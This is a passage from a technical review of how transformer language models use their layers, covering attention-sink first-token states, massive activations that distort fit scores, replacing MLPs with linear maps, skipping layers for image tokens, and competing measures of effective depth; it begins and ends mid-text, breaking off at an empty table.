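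Chained questions, such as who the mother of someone's wife is, are harder for one layer. For a chain of k facts, Ravfogel and colleagues construct a k-layer model that looks up one fact per layer. If the model can write down each intermediate answer, one layer is enough for a chain of any length. They also prove that a model that answers without writing these down needs either very large vectors or many more weights as the chain grows. The proof sets a minimum for the model's size, not its number of layers, so it doesn't rule out a model with fewer than k layers.

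## Which tokens can do with a simple map

A model needs several nonlinear MLPs to identify an athlete's sport from the athlete's name, but for the first token of a text, a table of stored vectors can replace every layer without error. Most tokens fall between these extremes, and researchers disagree about whether the type of token or its context determines how simple a map will do.

### The first token

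Most current language models use causal attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself. Its attention weight is 1 in every head, whatever the queries and keys are, so attention adds

a = Σ OV · x

where x is the token's rescaled state and the sum runs over the layer's heads, each with its own O and V. Nothing enters from any other token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, point out that all the first token's later states are then a function of its starting vector alone, as if an MLP had produced them.

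The vocabulary is finite, so one can compute these states in advance. For Llama 3 8B, with about 128,000 tokens and states of 4,096 entries, a table of final states would hold about 525 million numbers. If every text begins with the same special start token, one row is enough. Later tokens attend to the first one in every layer, so the table must also include its state at each layer. For a single start token, that is about 131,000 numbers.

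The table works because the input can take only a limited number of values, so its success doesn't show how nonlinear the layers are. A table for the second token would already be impractical, because that token's states depend on two tokens and Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion pairs.

The one exception is a text that opens with the same token repeated many times. The value vectors of these copies are identical, so their weighted average is the same whatever the attention weights are, and every copy gets the same state as the first. Gu and colleagues prove this for models without a separate vector for each position, such as Llama and Mistral. It does not hold for GPT-2, which adds a different learned vector at each position.

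### How the first token distorts average scores

The few extremely large entries in the first token's state may make some early layers hard to remove, and they also affect average scores. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found at most four such entries among the roughly 40,000 in a Llama 2 7B hidden state covering several tokens. Such entries are often several orders of magnitude larger than the median. In Llama 2 13B, they occur only at the starting token, always in the same two dimensions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that they can make the token's state hundreds or even thousands of times larger than those of other tokens.

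A score based on squared errors gives far too much weight to a token whose state has a much larger norm than the others. Suppose texts are 512 tokens long, ordinary states have norm 1, and the first token's state has norm 100 and is always the same. The first token then contributes 100²/512 ≈ 19.5 to the average squared norm, and all the others together contribute about 1. A map that predicts the first token's state exactly and nothing about the rest has an R² of about 0.95.

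Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect in sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a state from a few learned features. Let w be the share of variance along the single widest direction. If the rebuilt state is nearly exact in that direction, then

share missed elsewhere ≈ share missed overall / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the widest direction.

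Delisle and Tan's algebra also applies to maps between layers, which they did not study. In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, w is 97%, so all other directions together hold only 3% of the variance. A linear map that scores 0.99 on such states could miss a third of that 3%. Razzhigaev and colleagues' linearity score can have the same problem whenever the first token is included, because it pools all tokens into one matrix. Scores on updates should be less distorted, except in the layers that create or remove the large entries, because the first token's state hardly changes between those layers.

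Leaving out the first token solves the problem only in some models. It reduced w from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but w stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Other tokens can have very large states too. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that in Qwen3-8B a second token, often a digit or the first content word, sometimes has such a state from the middle layers on.

Tokens with very large states can also make a score look too low. The autoencoders in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* rebuilt these states badly, and at layers 6–15 of Qwen3-8B fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all the error. A fair test would therefore identify these tokens by the length of their states and score them separately.

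### Punctuation and context

For ordinary tokens, one can fit a single matrix to all of them and see which ones it fits badly. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, did this for each pair of adjacent layers. They fitted the best matrix A with the method behind their earlier linearity score, then computed an error for each token:

error = ‖Ahₗ − hₗ₊₁‖

They also measured how much of the preceding text each token's states contain. They combined one token's states from all layers into a single vector and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. A lower reconstruction loss means the token's states contain more of that text.

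On Wikipedia text, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" carried the most context in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, while nouns carried some of the least. The researchers suggest that models use these seemingly minor tokens to collect information about the text so far.

Tokens that carried more context also tended to have smaller linear errors. The paper calls this correlation strong, but over 13 models its median was 0.37, with a range from 0.05 in Llama-3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma-2-9b. Squaring these figures shows that the two measures share 13% of their variation at the median, 0.3% at the lowest and 31% at the highest.

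Both correlations are so weak that a type of token can rank high on context and still be average on linearity, so punctuation isn't necessarily the most linear type.

A more basic problem is that the error formula doesn't divide by the length of the state. Suppose one token has a state of length 10 and an error of 1, and another has a state of length 2 and an error of 0.5. The map is off by 10% for the first token and 25% for the second, but the second counts as more linear under the formula. If tokens that carry much context have shorter states, the correlation could arise without any difference in how the layers process them. Averaging the error over layers adds to the problem because layers with longer states count more.

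A comparison of two models suggests that something like this affects the results. The correlation was 0.05 in Llama-3 8B and 0.33 in its instruction-tuned version, which has the same architecture. Instruction tuning seems unlikely to have changed the model's basic treatment of punctuation that much. A few very long states could more easily change the correlation, though the researchers did not test this.

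In another experiment, deleting common function words from the prompts lowered Llama-3 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 43.0% to 36.5%, and deleting punctuation lowered it to 41.9%. When GPT-4o deleted only the words and marks it classed as unnecessary for the meaning, accuracy was 40.3%. The model therefore makes some use of these tokens, although part of the loss may come from the unnatural text. This means later tokens can depend on a token even when a matrix handles it well.

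### Choosing a matrix or an MLP for each token

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Balogh replaced one MLP at a time with a matrix fitted on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. He measured the effect on predictions instead of the error in the vectors. The table gives the rise in perplexity for the best and worst layers he tested.

| Model | Layers tested | Smallest rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
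| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% | 118% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% | 29% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% | 32% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% | 513% |

The largest rise in Pythia-2.8B came from replacing the first layer, and replacing layers in the middle caused much smaller rises. Balogh thinks Pythia's MLPs are harder to replace partly because they run in parallel with attention and so have to do more of the computation themselves. The amount of fitting data may also contribute. By the rough overfitting formula given earlier, fitting the matrix on 10,000 tokens leaves its error about 11% above the best possible in GPT-2 Medium (width 1,024) and about 34% above it in Pythia-2.8B (width 2,560).

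Within a layer, as already noted, a small share of tokens suffered most of the damage. Let δ be the change in one token's loss:

δ = loss with the matrix − loss with the MLP

At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, counting from 0, the median δ was 0.003 nats, but for 5% of tokens it was at least 0.45 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct next token by at least 36%. These tokens alone would raise perplexity by at least 2.3%. Replacing the whole MLP in layers 2 to 15 raised perplexity by only 1.6–2.5%, so gains and losses must nearly cancel over the other 95% of tokens.

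Balogh then trained a gate that chooses between the matrix and the full MLP at each position. The simplest version is a logistic classifier, which picks the matrix if a weighted sum of the entries of the MLP's input is high enough. For training, he usually labelled the half of positions with the lowest δ as suitable for the matrix.

The gate predicted these labels poorly. Given one suitable and one unsuitable position, it ranked them correctly 54–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, it sent 25–56% of GPT-2 positions to the matrix while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

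This result is less impressive than it sounds. If replacing the MLP at every position raises perplexity by 1.6–2.5%, replacing it at a random 40% of positions should raise it by only about 0.6–1.0%. Balogh compared the gate with replacing the MLP everywhere, but not with replacing it at randomly chosen positions.

At layer 9, where the gate worked best in GPT-2 Medium, it used the matrix at 35% of positions and perplexity fell by 0.10%. That is better than expected from random choice, but the drop is too small to support Balogh's conclusion that the full MLP does harm there. He measured perplexity on 12,000 tokens, so if δ has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, chance alone would move the result by about 0.1%. He also picked the best of four gates for each layer.

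Replacing the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 with matrices all at once raised perplexity by 17.9% before any further training, about twice the increase expected from the separate replacements. Balogh also replaced MLPs one by one and trained the rest of the model briefly after each step. With five replaced, perplexity was the same as in the original model, and with twelve it was 72% higher. The original model had no such training, so the result for five does not show that those MLPs could be replaced without raising perplexity.

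### Does the type of token matter?

The gate's choices correlated with whether a token was a function word such as "of" or "the", and Balogh at first took this as the explanation. He then tested it on 50,000 tokens, using 13 features that included word frequency, part of speech and position in the text. Together, the features explained 0.2% of the variation in δ at layer 1, 1.3% at layer 12 and 0.8% at layer 23.

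He also listed the 221 tokens that seemed to need the MLP most at layer 12, those with an average δ above 0.05 over at least ten occurrences. He then looked them up in other texts.

| | Other Wikipedia articles | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Listed tokens found | 149 | 100 |
| Still above 0.05 | 31.5% | 22.0% |
| Correlation with the first text | 0.041 | −0.062 |

In the other Wikipedia articles, 27% of the listed tokens had a negative average, meaning the matrix predicted better than the MLP. The average for "side" fell from 0.42 to 0.08 in fiction. Balogh concludes that context determines whether a token needs the MLP and that the token's identity is useless for predicting this.

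A list of hard tokens built this way is clearly no use in practice, but the test is too noisy to rule out an effect of token type. With the same standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the average of ten occurrences has a standard error of 0.06, which is more than the threshold for getting on the list. Many tokens were probably listed by chance and would fall back towards the average in new text.

Balogh trained one gate on the token's starting vector and another on everything the model had added to it since, to separate the token's identity from its context. The table gives the share of pairs each gate ranked correctly.

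| Layer of GPT-2 Medium | Full input | Starting vector only | Added part only | Token type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.6% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 54.5% |
| 12 | 57.9% | 56.8% | 57.5% | 57.9% |
| 23 | 60.9% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 60.7% |

Layer 23 was the only layer where the added part clearly did better than the starting vector. The added part also contains more than context, because earlier MLPs add vectors that depend on the token itself. The last column, which Balogh does not discuss, is hard to reconcile with his conclusion, because the gate based on token type did about as well as the one with the full input.

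Most of the variation in δ may depend on neither the token nor its context. The loss depends on which word actually comes next, and the model's state at that point doesn't determine that word, so no gate could predict this part of δ. For example, if the matrix makes "cat" more likely and "dog" less likely, δ is negative when the text continues with "cat" and positive when it continues with "dog", even though the token and its context are the same.

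The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because Razzhigaev and colleagues compared types of tokens, while Balogh tried to predict single occurrences. He too found that content words needed the MLP more than punctuation did at every layer, but the differences within each type were much larger than those between types, so a single occurrence can differ greatly from the average for its type.

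*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the role of context. In half the layers of GPT-2 Small, a few neurons seem to switch between a roughly linear default and a nonlinear correction for particular contexts. The pattern was weaker or absent in GPT-2 Medium and Large, so it may be specific to small models.

Results on skipping layers seem to suggest the opposite for punctuation. In *What Layers When*, Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) added learned gates that shrink the output of each attention sublayer and MLP in Llama and Gemma models. During training, a penalty pushed the gates towards zero, so they stayed open only where the output was useful. Each layer then skipped the tokens with the lowest gate values. Early layers used the most computation on the start token and punctuation, while deeper layers used more on content words.

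A token can need an update without needing a nonlinear one. The start token is the clearest example. A stored vector reproduces its state exactly, but if the model skipped the layer that creates the very large entries in that state, later attention heads would lose the token they normally rely on. Punctuation may also need a large early-layer update that a matrix could supply.

The gates choose much better than chance. With 15% of computation saved, Llama-3.2-1B scored 22.1% on two tests that require written answers, compared with 1.7% when it skipped tokens at random. But about half of this gain depended on training the model together with the gates. In a separate comparison at the same saving, accuracy was 23.2% with joint training and 12.7% when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the same data, then froze it and trained only the gates. The gates' choices therefore reflect a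 model that has adapted to skipping, and the original model may use its layers differently.

### A test that would settle it

Razzhigaev and colleagues measured errors across one layer at a time, and Balogh mostly replaced single MLPs. Neither tested how well one map replaces several consecutive layers for different tokens. A simple map that works for a token across one layer could fail across eight, because attention has more layers in which to bring in new information from other tokens.

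A better experiment would fit one map to a whole block of consecutive layers, using far more than 10,000 tokens, then apply it at a single position and run the full layers everywhere else. The KL divergence from the intact model, at that position and later ones, would measure the damage without depending on the actual next token. Comparing this with skipping the layers at the same position would show how much the map contributes.

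With hundreds of occurrences of each token, in several kinds of text, one could separate the variation in KL divergence between tokens from the variation among occurrences of the same token. If much of the variation were between tokens and the averages carried over to new texts, a list of easy tokens would work. The analysis should also account for the predicted word, which may matter more than the current token. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, found that function words become the model's top-ranked prediction at much earlier layers than content words do.

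### Image tokens

Image tokens are the clearest case of a whole class of tokens that needs less computation. In models that accept images, a separate network called the vision encoder turns an image into hundreds or thousands of vectors. The language model processes these vectors as if they were tokens, in the same layers as the text.

High linearity scores between adjacent layers are weak evidence that layers are easy to replace for image tokens. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) found almost perfect linearity for both image and text tokens in two multimodal models. But it used only 1,563 text tokens, each a vector of 4,096 entries, so a matrix could fit the text exactly whatever the layers did. The fit for the 21,964 image tokens is more meaningful, though the score would also be high if each layer changed the vectors only slightly.

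In *Streamline Without Sacrifice*, Wu, Lu and Liu (2025) tested replacing the layers for image tokens. Their main model was based on Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers. From a chosen layer on, a small MLP in each layer updated the image tokens in place of attention and the usual MLP. Each small MLP had 9.4 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the full layer. Text tokens still went through the full layers and could attend to the image tokens. They trained the new MLPs first and then the whole model.

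The models were tested on five benchmarks that require reading documents, charts and other text in images. The table shows their scores relative to the unmodified model, and how much computation they save on a prompt with 2,880 image tokens and 50 text tokens.

| Small MLPs replace layers for image tokens | Relative score | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|
| From the first layer on | 65.1% | 80% |
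| From layer 12 on | 99.3% | 50% |
| From layer 16 on | 100.4% | 40% |

Image tokens could thus do without the full layers in more than half of the model. They still needed the early layers, mostly for the MLPs. When only attention between image tokens was removed, from the first layer on, the retrained model kept 87.2% of its score.

These results don't show that image tokens need fewer sequential steps. Each layer still had its own small MLP, so an image token whose layers were replaced from layer 16 on went through 16 small MLPs in a row. Wu and colleagues did not try replacing the whole stretch with one map, or each MLP with a matrix. They report that leaving the image tokens unchanged severely reduced performance in an early attempt.

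Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless got good results in *ViCA* by leaving them unchanged in every layer. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is also based on Vicuna-7B, and compared the model's performance with and without retraining.

| Updates removed for image tokens | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 91.7% | 100.2% |
| MLP, all layers | 71.2% | 99.2% |
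| MLP, all layers except 5–11 | 96.8% | 100.5% |

The final design removes both kinds of update and lets text tokens attend to the image in only a few layers. It kept about 98% of the original accuracy with 4% of the computation on image tokens.

The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference from Wu and colleagues' 65.1%. Liu and colleagues mostly used general questions about images, which require less fine detail than reading a dense document. The figures without retraining also show that the original model used its MLPs on image tokens, mainly in layers 5–11, though retraining allowed it to work without them.

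After those layers, the image tokens kept changing, but the changes had almost no effect on the answer. *Attend, Transform, or Silence* (2026) likewise found that late updates to image tokens are less useful than their size suggests, and it leaves these tokens unchanged after layer 24. A rule that keeps a layer because it changes the state a lot would therefore waste computation on image tokens.

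The model never has to predict anything from an image token, so the token's state matters only if a text token attends to it in a later layer. The last layer's updates to image tokens therefore have no effect on the output, as *ShortV* (2025) points out. Both points also hold for every text token in a prompt except the last, once the model is writing an answer. Perplexity tests don't show this because they score the prediction at every position, so a simple map may work for many more prompt tokens in ordinary use than those tests suggest, as long as attention can still pass the necessary information from them to later tokens.

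## How much of their depth language models use

A layer can change a state a lot and still matter little for the answer, as the results for image tokens showed. Several groups have measured in other ways how trained models use their layers. Many report an effective depth, the number of layers a model uses for new computation, but they define "use" differently. Their estimates range from little more than one layer to more than 95% of the model.

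### The size and direction of each update

Csordás and colleagues made most of their measurements on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten problems from the GSM8K mathematics benchmark. They divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the state entering that layer:

relative size = ‖uₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖

The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, fell sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Attention updates shrank the most. The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, but in Qwen 3 8B and 14B the ratio fell less in the later layers.

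Some decline would happen in any such model, because the state grows as layers add to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. Suppose the updates are independent random vectors of length 1. Their dot products average zero, so after L layers

E‖u₁ + … + u_L‖² = L

The state then has a typical length of √L, and the next update is only 1/√L as long as the state, which is a quarter after 16 layers and an eighth after 64. A late layer could keep its influence by producing longer updates, but normalisation gives every layer an input of standard size, so longer updates generally require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that weak late layers are a structural consequence of the state's growth.

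But growth alone would make the relative size fall smoothly. Between 40 and 41 layers, 1/√L falls only from 0.158 to 0.156, so growth alone can't explain a sharp drop near the middle of Llama.

The direction of the updates changes at about the same place. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each update and the state it changes. A negative value means the layer removes some of what the state contains, a positive value means it strengthens some of that content, and zero means it writes in a new direction. The similarity was near zero in the first layer, briefly positive, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It became positive around the middle, which suggests that the later layers mainly strengthen features already there.

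This measure can miss new information. An update that removes one unit along the state's direction and adds three units at right angles to it has a cosine similarity of −0.32, so it would count as erasure even though most of it is new. An update with a positive cosine similarity can also be mostly new, so the switch near the middle doesn't prove that the later layers add nothing new.

### Skipping one layer at a time

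To find out which layers depend on each other, Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt twice, once normally and once with a single layer skipped. For each later layer l, they compared its normal update uₗ with its update ūₗ in the second run:

effect on layer l = ‖uₗ − ūₗ‖ / ‖uₗ‖

They took the largest value over all positions and prompts, because some layers might matter only on rare occasions.

Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the updates made by later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the model's predictions about as much. The late layers therefore seem to do necessary work without relying heavily on one another, like the attention-free MLPs that Bercovich and colleagues merged. This independence is only relative, because Kim and Lim measured substantial dependence between neighbouring layers.

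A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only at positions up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the very top. A late layer's output at one position therefore mostly affects the prediction made at that position.

Attention in late layers is still useful. For example, Qwen3-8B can't copy a name from earlier in the prompt without it. Late attention can read information that early layers wrote at an earlier token, and skipping a late layer at that token doesn't remove the information.

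The logit lens, which decodes a prediction directly from an intermediate layer, showed the same boundary. Around the middle of the model, the lens's predictions began to approach the model's final ones, and the five most likely tokens in each began to overlap. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the model integrates information and the second half mostly refines the next-token probabilities.

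They also looked for direct links between layers by subtracting one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. A few pairs of layers showed strong effects, including some that weren't close together. Some pairs acted across tokens, as induction heads do.

Models in these two families commonly divide into a first half that builds and a second half that refines, but Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers made little use of what other early layers had computed at previous tokens, and its late layers were more important than its early ones. It began to combine information from earlier tokens at around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer transferred most of that information.

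### Whether harder problems use more layers

Since steps that build on one another need successive layers, problems with more steps should rely more on late layers if the model solves them step by step within one pass. To test this, Csordás and colleagues defined a depth score:

d = Σₗ l·eₗ / Σₗ eₗ

Here eₗ is the average effect that skipping layer l has on later layers at future tokens. If layers 10 and 30 matter equally and no others matter, the score is 20. If layer 30 matters three times as much as layer 10, the score is 25.

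The score stayed about the same as problems got harder in two datasets. One test used 20 mathematics problems at each difficulty level of MATH, and the other used 20 questions at each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, a dataset of chained factual questions.

The score does respond to differences between models. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied it to models that gain layers during training instead of starting with all of them. These models had higher scores than ordinary ones, especially on mathematics, and skipping their late layers hurt their performance more. When the researchers decoded predictions with a fitted map, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer.

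But the depth score counts only effects on future tokens. If the model carries out several steps in a row at the last token before the answer and uses the result only for the prediction at that position, the score won't count those steps.

Csordás and colleagues tested up to which layer a model still needs a token by replacing the token's state at one layer with an average state and running the remaining layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens in an arithmetic problem stayed important until about the middle of the model, whether their numbers belonged to an early or a late step. The researchers take this as evidence that the model doesn't solve the steps one after another.

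However, the test shows only when the model has finished reading a token. The last token could still combine the numbers in sequence after that. In Mamidanna and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the last token had collected the numbers by the middle of the model and then passed through fifteen more layers, which would have been enough for several sequential steps.

Training also affects how much of their depth models use. Csordás and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic from scratch, and these models used later layers for later steps. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems seemed to make it use more of its depth, but in individual examples the change was mostly limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer. Transformers can therefore learn to spread steps over layers, even if this is seldom visible after ordinary pretraining.

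### Matching a shallow model with a deeper one

A deeper model might use its extra layers for computations that a shallower model doesn't do. Csordás and colleagues tested this on two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they fitted a linear map from the small model's states to the large model's and measured the relative error. The 1,344 maps took 80 days of GPU time.

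Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, a layer halfway through the small model best predicted the states halfway through the large one. If the large model did something entirely new in its last 20 layers, their states should have been hard to predict from any layer of the small model. The researchers conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

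This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Both models receive the same tokens and predict the same next token, so their early layers would resemble each other, and so would their late layers, even if their middle layers computed different things. Relative error could also miss a new computation that affected the output through a few low-variance directions. The researchers also tested only one pair of models.

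In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) found that extra layers are not always spread evenly. They trained a lens for each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models and identified the directions in the state that each lens corrected most. These directions changed quickly from layer to layer at first, then slowly, then quickly again. The three phases took up about 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers on average.

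The table shows how many layers each phase gained for every layer added to the model.

| Model family | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.11 |

If all three phases grew in proportion to the model's depth, these numbers would match the phases' average shares of 0.20, 0.59 and 0.21. OLMo 2's numbers are fairly close to these shares, but in Qwen2.5 nearly all the extra layers are in the middle phase. Each trend is based on only a few models.

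Deeper models perform better. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of benchmark scores. Depth predicted performance (p < 0.0001) even after they accounted for the width of the hidden states and of the MLPs, and the result held when they grouped models by family. Better training could explain part of the association, since the regression had no variable for the amount or quality of the training data, but the result gives no reason to think that the extra layers are wasted.

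### A constant ratio that depends on the measure

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned some of these measurements into a single number per model. They studied Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and marked the end of the effective layers in three ways:

- the layer where the similarity between update and state turns from negative to positive
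- the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the logit lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3

The table gives the resulting share of layers on GSM8K for the base models.

| Model | Layers | Change of direction | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
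| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays roughly constant as models grow, apart from a mild increase on the two lens measures. The comparison covers only three depths, because the two smallest models both have 28 layers.

Training for long reasoning didn't raise the ratio either. The researchers compared these models with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. On GSM8K, the ratio measured by change of direction stayed at 0.65 for the 14B model and fell from 0.73 to 0.67 for the 32B model. The researchers attribute the fine-tuned models' better reasoning to the longer text they write, not to deeper computation for each token. Each token a model writes gives it another pass through all its layers, so it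 can carry out more steps without using more layers per pass.

Harder tasks also made little difference. The 32B base model scored 0.69 on HellaSwag, 0.73 on GSM8K and 0.73 on AIME24, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students.

The differences between the measures are larger than any of these. For the 32B model on GSM8K, 17 layers count as refinement when measured by change of direction, but only four when measured by overlap of top tokens. The first result fits the idea that a good part of the model only refines its prediction. The second suggests that the prediction hardly resembles the final one until the last few layers. The measures can also vary erratically between benchmarks. By KL divergence, the R1-trained 1.5B model scored 0.07 on GSM8K but 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.89 on AIME24. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, particularly the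 two based on the logit lens.

Another definition gives far lower numbers. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared the hidden states of every pair of layers on 10,000 text passages, using a similarity score between 0 and 1. Their formula amounts to

effective depth = 1 / (average similarity over all pairs of layers)

where the average includes each layer paired with itself. If all the states were unrelated, a model with L layers would score L, and if they were all the same it would score 1. The models with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30, although they have 32 to 64 layers.

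These low scores don't mean that the models use only one or two layers. Suppose all updates have the same size and none are correlated, so every layer adds something completely new. The state after layer m still contains the updates of all the layers before it, and its similarity to the state after an earlier layer l is l/m. Averaged over all pairs, this comes to (L + 1)/(2L), so

effective depth = 2L / (L + 1)

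which is below 2 for any number of layers. For 32 layers it is 1.94. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 1.5, and the same architecture with random weights scored about 1.1. The score therefore mostly reflects the fact that layers add to a shared state. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored below 2L/(L + 1), which Gahtan and colleagues trace mainly to correlations between the layers' updates, not to unused layers.

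### When the predicted word settles

All these studies average over many tokens. Gupta and colleagues instead grouped tokens by type and recorded the earliest layer at which a tuned lens's top prediction matched the model's final one. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, this was around layer 5 on average when the model predicted a determiner such as "the", and close to layer 20 when it predicted a noun, verb or adjective.

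The number of layers needed to recall a fact also varied. One-token answers first became the top prediction at around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3. For three-token answers, Pythia needed about 27 layers to predict the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. After "New York", for example, "City" is easy to predict.

The early result for function words is weaker evidence than it looks. A lens with almost no information ranks "the" first everywhere, so it would be right from the first layer on wherever the model eventually predicts "the". Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last time each token moved into first place and found the same order of word types, but a default guess that happens to be right would pass this test too. At layer 5, "the" may rank first only because the model hasn't yet computed anything that favors another token. The results for facts don't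 have this problem, because "City" isn't a default guess.

In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Yuan-Chao Hu (2026) measured where tokens settle in text that each of six models had written itself. A token settles at the earliest layer from which the logit lens's top token stays the same as the final one. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the model ranged from 33% in the base model Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and it was above half in five of the six models. If settling layers were spread evenly, the share would be 25%.

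The models are also hard to compare because they wrote different texts. Each continued nine plain prompts by always choosing its most likely next token, which encourages repetition. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B used only 45 different tokens. Repeating a phrase probably takes fewer layers than writing something new, so Llama's low share may be partly due to its repetitive text.

The measured settling layer also depends on the lens. In the 32B versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, Lombardo and colleagues found that after the first layer, a trained lens already ranked the model's final prediction first at about 20% of positions. The logit lens identified almost none of these predictions until the last phase. Some of the trained lens's early successes are probably guesses of common words. But a late settling layer under the logit lens can also mean that the information was there earlier,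 in a form the model's output step couldn't read.

Even with the same lens, the definition of "settled" can change the result. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) counts a token as settled only when the whole next-token distribution is close to the final one. If the top token stays the same while its probability rises from 40% to 90%, the token may have settled under Yuan-Chao Hu's definition but not under this one.

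### A test with chains of family relations

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) controlled difficulty more tightly. It tested models on short stories about family relations, with 100 stories for each chain length from two to ten relations. For example, a story might say that Ana has a son, Ben, and that Ben has a sister, Cleo. The model then had to complete a sentence saying that Cleo is Ana's "daughter". Every answer was a single token, so the model had to work it out without writing down intermediate steps.

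They first applied the logit lens to the last token before the answer. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In some larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains. This suggests that longer chains take more layers. However, the models also got more of the short chains right, which could explain part of the gap, because the rise in a curve that ends higher can become noticeable earlier even if both curves start rising at the same layer.

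They then traced how information moves between tokens. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. They then restored the original state of one token at one layer and measured how much of the original answer came back. If restoring the changed word at a given layer no longer brings the answer back, its information has already moved to other tokens by that layer. The information has reached the last token once restoring that token alone is enough to recover the answer.

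In longer stories, information left the changed word at earlier layers. Curth and colleagues interpret this as the model using more of its layers to combine the relations. But the information also tended to reach the last token earlier. If departure and arrival both moved earlier by the same number of layers, the model would start sooner without using more layers in between. When they repeated the test with more varied relations, the information didn't arrive earlier. They describe the evidence for pretrained models as limited.

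Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. Training all the weights made the effect clearer. The models solved longer chains in later layers and used much more of their depth to combine information, but they lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When the researchers trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled longer chains well. The logit lens showed little difference in depth between short and long chains in these models, although restoring states still suggested that longer chains used more layers. The researchers suggest that a model may be unable to use more layers for reasoning if it also needs them for ordinary language.

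Hu and colleagues may have found no such effect because they averaged over all tokens, which can hide large changes in a few of them. Suppose the difficult steps take up 5% of the tokens in a written solution, and these tokens need ten more layers on a harder problem. If the other 95%, which are ordinary words and symbols, are equally easy in both solutions, the average rises by only half a layer.

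### How one token can be both shallow and deep

The studies also disagree because they measure different things, and the measures can conflict even for one token. Suppose an eight-layer model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts either "Paris" or "the" as the next word. Three numbers describe the last token's state: one represents a stored fact and isn't used by the output step, and the other two are the scores for "Paris" and "the".

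| After layer | Stored fact | Score for "Paris" | Score for "the" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
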